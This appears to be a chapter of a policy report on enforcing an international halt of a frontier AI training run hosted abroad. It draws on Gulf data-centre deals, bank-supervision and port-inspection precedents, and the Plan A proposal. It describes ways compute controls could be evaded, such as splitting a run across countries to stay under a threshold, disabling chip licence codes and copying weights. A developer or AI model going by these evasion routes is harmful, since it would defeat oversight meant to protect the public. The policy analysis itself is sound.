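Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. One of the biggest projects elsewhere is the UAE–US AI Campus, planned at 5 gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

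The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. The UAE could probably stop a training run there within minutes if the ruling family wanted to, but an ordinary regulator would find it hard to act against the family's wishes.

G42 builds Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi*. The United States could therefore give orders to the operators as well as to the chip suppliers. The announced uses are mainly running finished models and doing scientific work, but the same chips can train models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares four US–Gulf deals in *U.S. AI Statecraft* and stresses that they differ in who has operational control and how much sovereignty the host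 keeps. A halt agreement should therefore require each host to show that it can stop a computing job in each data centre.

In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity and says the Iran war has not delayed its plans (Al-Eqtisadiah, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026).

In November 2025 the United States let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Tern's chips, 35,000 of them would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about eight days. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the department's export-control bureau will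 monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) lists publicising these requirements as a policy consideration. Other parties to a halt agreement would also need to read them to tell whether a licence helped or hindered inspections.

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for American technology. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might require Chinese inspectors to visit the sites that these terms are meant to keep China out of. The United States would probably have to rewrite the terms first, or accept inspectors from a third country that China trusted.

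### Export law, market law and the host's own law

The US government has firmer control over where chips go than over who uses them. Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have extended licensing to most of the world and to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, and has since handled the big Gulf sales through individual deals.

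Renting a chip differs from buying one because nothing is shipped when a customer logs in to a foreign data centre. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries such as China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use more generally, and sent it to the Senate. The June dispute over Anthropic's models suggests that the gap in controls on remote use still existed then.

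*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a duty on American companies to report large foreign computing jobs in data centres they own. The duty came from an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

None of these rules depends on what a model can do, but the United States could add a condition to its chip licences barring the data centre's owner from running any job the international body had halted. An owner waiting for its next delivery would have a strong reason to comply. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the country that leads in deploying computing power worldwide will have critical leverage over the rules for using it. The United States would have less leverage if the owner could buy comparable chips from China.

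A host country that halted an American company's training run might fear losing access to American models in return. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that when the June letter led Anthropic to withdraw its models, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. An agreement should therefore forbid that kind of retaliation.

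The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trains the model. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. If Tern's British developer planned to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission even though none of its chips were there. But the Commission could not send inspectors into an Emirati data centre without the UAE's consent.

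The UAE can normally inspect or close a building on its territory, and it controls the permits and the electricity. But a data centre that trains Tern may also run AI services for UAE ministries. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. The UAE would be reluctant to cut the power to such a site, so the agreement should require a way to stop one customer's job and leave the others running.

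A host country can also give up some of its legal authority over data centres on its territory. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments apply their own laws to some data centres in the kingdom, an arrangement often called a data embassy. A state that joined a halt agreement would have to keep the right to inspect these sites and enforce rulings there.

### How bank supervisors divided the work

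Bank supervisors faced this problem in the 1970s, as banks expanded abroad. In 1975 the Basel Committee agreed on principles known as the Basel Concordat. Home and host supervisors were to share responsibility for banks' foreign operations, and no foreign branch or subsidiary should escape supervision. The host would mainly check that a bank had enough cash to meet its payments, while the home supervisor would check the solvency of foreign branches. In 1982 the Luxembourg subsidiary of Banco Ambrosiano, an Italian bank, collapsed, and neither country accepted responsibility for it. The Committee revised the Concordat the next year and told home supervisors to assess each bank's worldwide business as a whole.

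The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) avoided having a home supervisor that could do this. It operated in about 70 countries, with a holding company in Luxembourg, its main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. Luxembourg's small supervisory authority was formally responsible for the group, which did almost all its business elsewhere. In the late 1980s several supervisors formed a college to share information, but none of them took charge of the whole group. Regulators in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991, after its auditors reported massive fraud.

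A year later the Basel Committee issued stricter minimum standards. Under these standards, a capable home authority must supervise the whole banking group and be able to get information from the group's foreign offices. Both the home and the host authority must consent before a bank opens an office abroad. If the host authority thinks the home authority is not capable enough, it can restrict the bank or keep it out. In 1995 the EU also required banks to have their head office in the country where they are registered.

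Like BCCI, an AI developer could register in one country, employ its researchers in a second and keep its chips in a third. A halt agreement should therefore define the home state as the one where the people who control the training run are based. It could also copy the rule on consent, so that a large run abroad could begin only after both states had agreed which institute would test the model and who would confirm a stop.

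### How ports deal with weak flag states

Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it and is responsible for its safety. Owners can choose their flag state. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries and earn fees from ships whose owners mostly live elsewhere, so a flag state may have little reason to be strict.

In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled its oil off Brittany. Four years later 14 European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. An inspector usually begins with the ship's certificates. If there are clear grounds to doubt them, the inspector examines the ship more closely and can detain it until the owner has fixed any dangerous faults. The port state must inform the flag state of the detention, and the owner can claim compensation if it was unjustified.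 The authorities share their results, inspect ships under poorly performing flags more often, and can ban a ship after repeated detentions.

A host state could treat Tern in much the same way. Instead of testing the model from scratch, it could check that the home institute had issued a current finding for the registered checkpoint, and demand a closer look if the finding had lapsed or an accredited institute had objected to it. However, unlike a detained ship, which stays in port, a copy of Tern could reach another country before the host had issued its order. The order would have to bind the developer everywhere, and every other host would have to refuse to host the training run.

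### Four ways to share responsibility for Tern

| Rule | The host has no institute | The home state refuses to act | The run uses several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state leads | The home institute tests as usual | Training continues | One decision covers every site, if the hosts obey |
| Host state leads | Nobody tests the model | The host can stop its own chips | The company moves work to the most lenient host |
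| Both must clear the run | Training waits until the host borrows testers | The host can withhold clearance | Every host has a veto, and the slowest one sets the pace |
| Either may halt | The home state can halt, or the host can rely on a foreign institute | The host can halt | One host stops only its share, unless its order binds the rest |

Requiring both states to clear a training run and allowing either state to halt it have the same result when the states disagree about whether the trigger has been crossed: training stops. The rules differ when one state makes no finding. If the host state has no testers, for example, the first rule holds up the run indefinitely, while the second lets it continue unless the other state halts it.

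The column on split runs matters because developers already train across several data centres. Tern's 60-day run takes about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company divided the chips equally among five countries, each host would see a job of about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under a filter of 10²⁵. Only someone who could add up the five jobs would know that the agreement applied. The company could also do the long pretraining stage in one country and the reinforcement learning in another, where the dangerous ability might first appear. Both examples are reasons to make the home state responsible for the whole run, as the Basel Committee did for banks.

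The best arrangement for Tern probably combines several of these rules. Both states would consent to the run before it started. The home state's institute would test the model and keep a record of every site, and the host would count the chips and confirm any stop. During the run, either state could order the 15-day provisional halt described earlier, and the order would bind all the sites. The state ordering it would need the same evidence as for any other halt, because otherwise a host could threaten to stop a foreign company's run to win a trade concession.

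Some host countries would still be unable to supervise anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes certifying countries, much as Trager and colleagues do, and allowing only certified countries to import advanced chips. It also proposes sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. A small country could operate such a system without employing anyone who understands virology. However, the import ban would do little about chips already in the country, and a government might pass the required laws but not enforce them.

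### Putting data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would have each side build new data centres in a third country near its rival. The United States might build in Mongolia, next to China, and China might build in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's data centres without attacking its home territory, as Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before the rival could take them. As a second safeguard, the chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code.

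Plan A needs something like this because it slows AI research while the world keeps building chips. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and a race to superintelligence that began in 2033 could then run 25 times as fast as one that began in 2030. The danger is substantial, since Plan A itself puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, as Friedman notes.

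Forethought doubts that the threat would work. If inspectors needed several days to detect cheating, the cheater might already have superintelligence, or have copied its weights and algorithms somewhere safe. It might also have disabled the codes or sent troops to defend its data centres. A third power would complicate matters further, because if some European data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

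The country that was cheated might also decide not to retaliate, because it would lose its own data centres as soon as it destroyed its rival's. The fear of retaliation that keeps countries from attacking each other with nuclear weapons could, under Plan A, keep them from enforcing the deal. Kokotajlo replies that the loss is meant to be large, so that governments act only against something worse. He accepts that a government might be too afraid to act, but thinks the world would still have gained several years.

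The host countries would also want something in return. Inside Mongolia reports that Mongolia presents itself as a neutral AI hub, with a cool climate and plenty of renewable energy potential, but scores only three out of five for AI readiness. Kokotajlo thinks many countries would volunteer because hosting would give them power, including the power to destroy the data centres themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) predicts that other countries would join as observers with hardly any vote, in exchange for benefits such as data centres on their territory. A government that could switch off a superpower's computers would be unlikely to accept such a limited role.

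Plan A needs data centres that an enemy can easily destroy, and recent attacks in the Gulf make it harder to persuade host countries to accept this. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that the UAE now plans to spread its campus across several sites, build some of them underground and add air defences. Dispersed and buried sites would be harder to inspect as well as harder to destroy.

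*5 plan a scenarios* considers putting the computing in a single shared location instead. That would make monitoring easy, but physical control of the site would be so valuable that states would struggle to agree where to put it.

Destruction is far too blunt for a model like Tern, since no government would sacrifice its own data centres over two extra laboratory steps. Licence codes that switch off individual chips would suit a halt trigger better, because they could stop 20,000 chips and leave the rest running. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include such codes in their design for a "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, along with a global chip registry and remote shutdown of large clusters. They acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them.

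Until such chips exist, the agreement would depend on hosts disconnecting a job when the international body tells them to. A neutral country could do this well if it had no financial interest in the outcome. Kokotajlo suggests attracting hosts by letting them own part of the data centres. But a part-owner would lose money whenever it enforced a halt, much as a flag state risks losing fees when it is strict with a ship.
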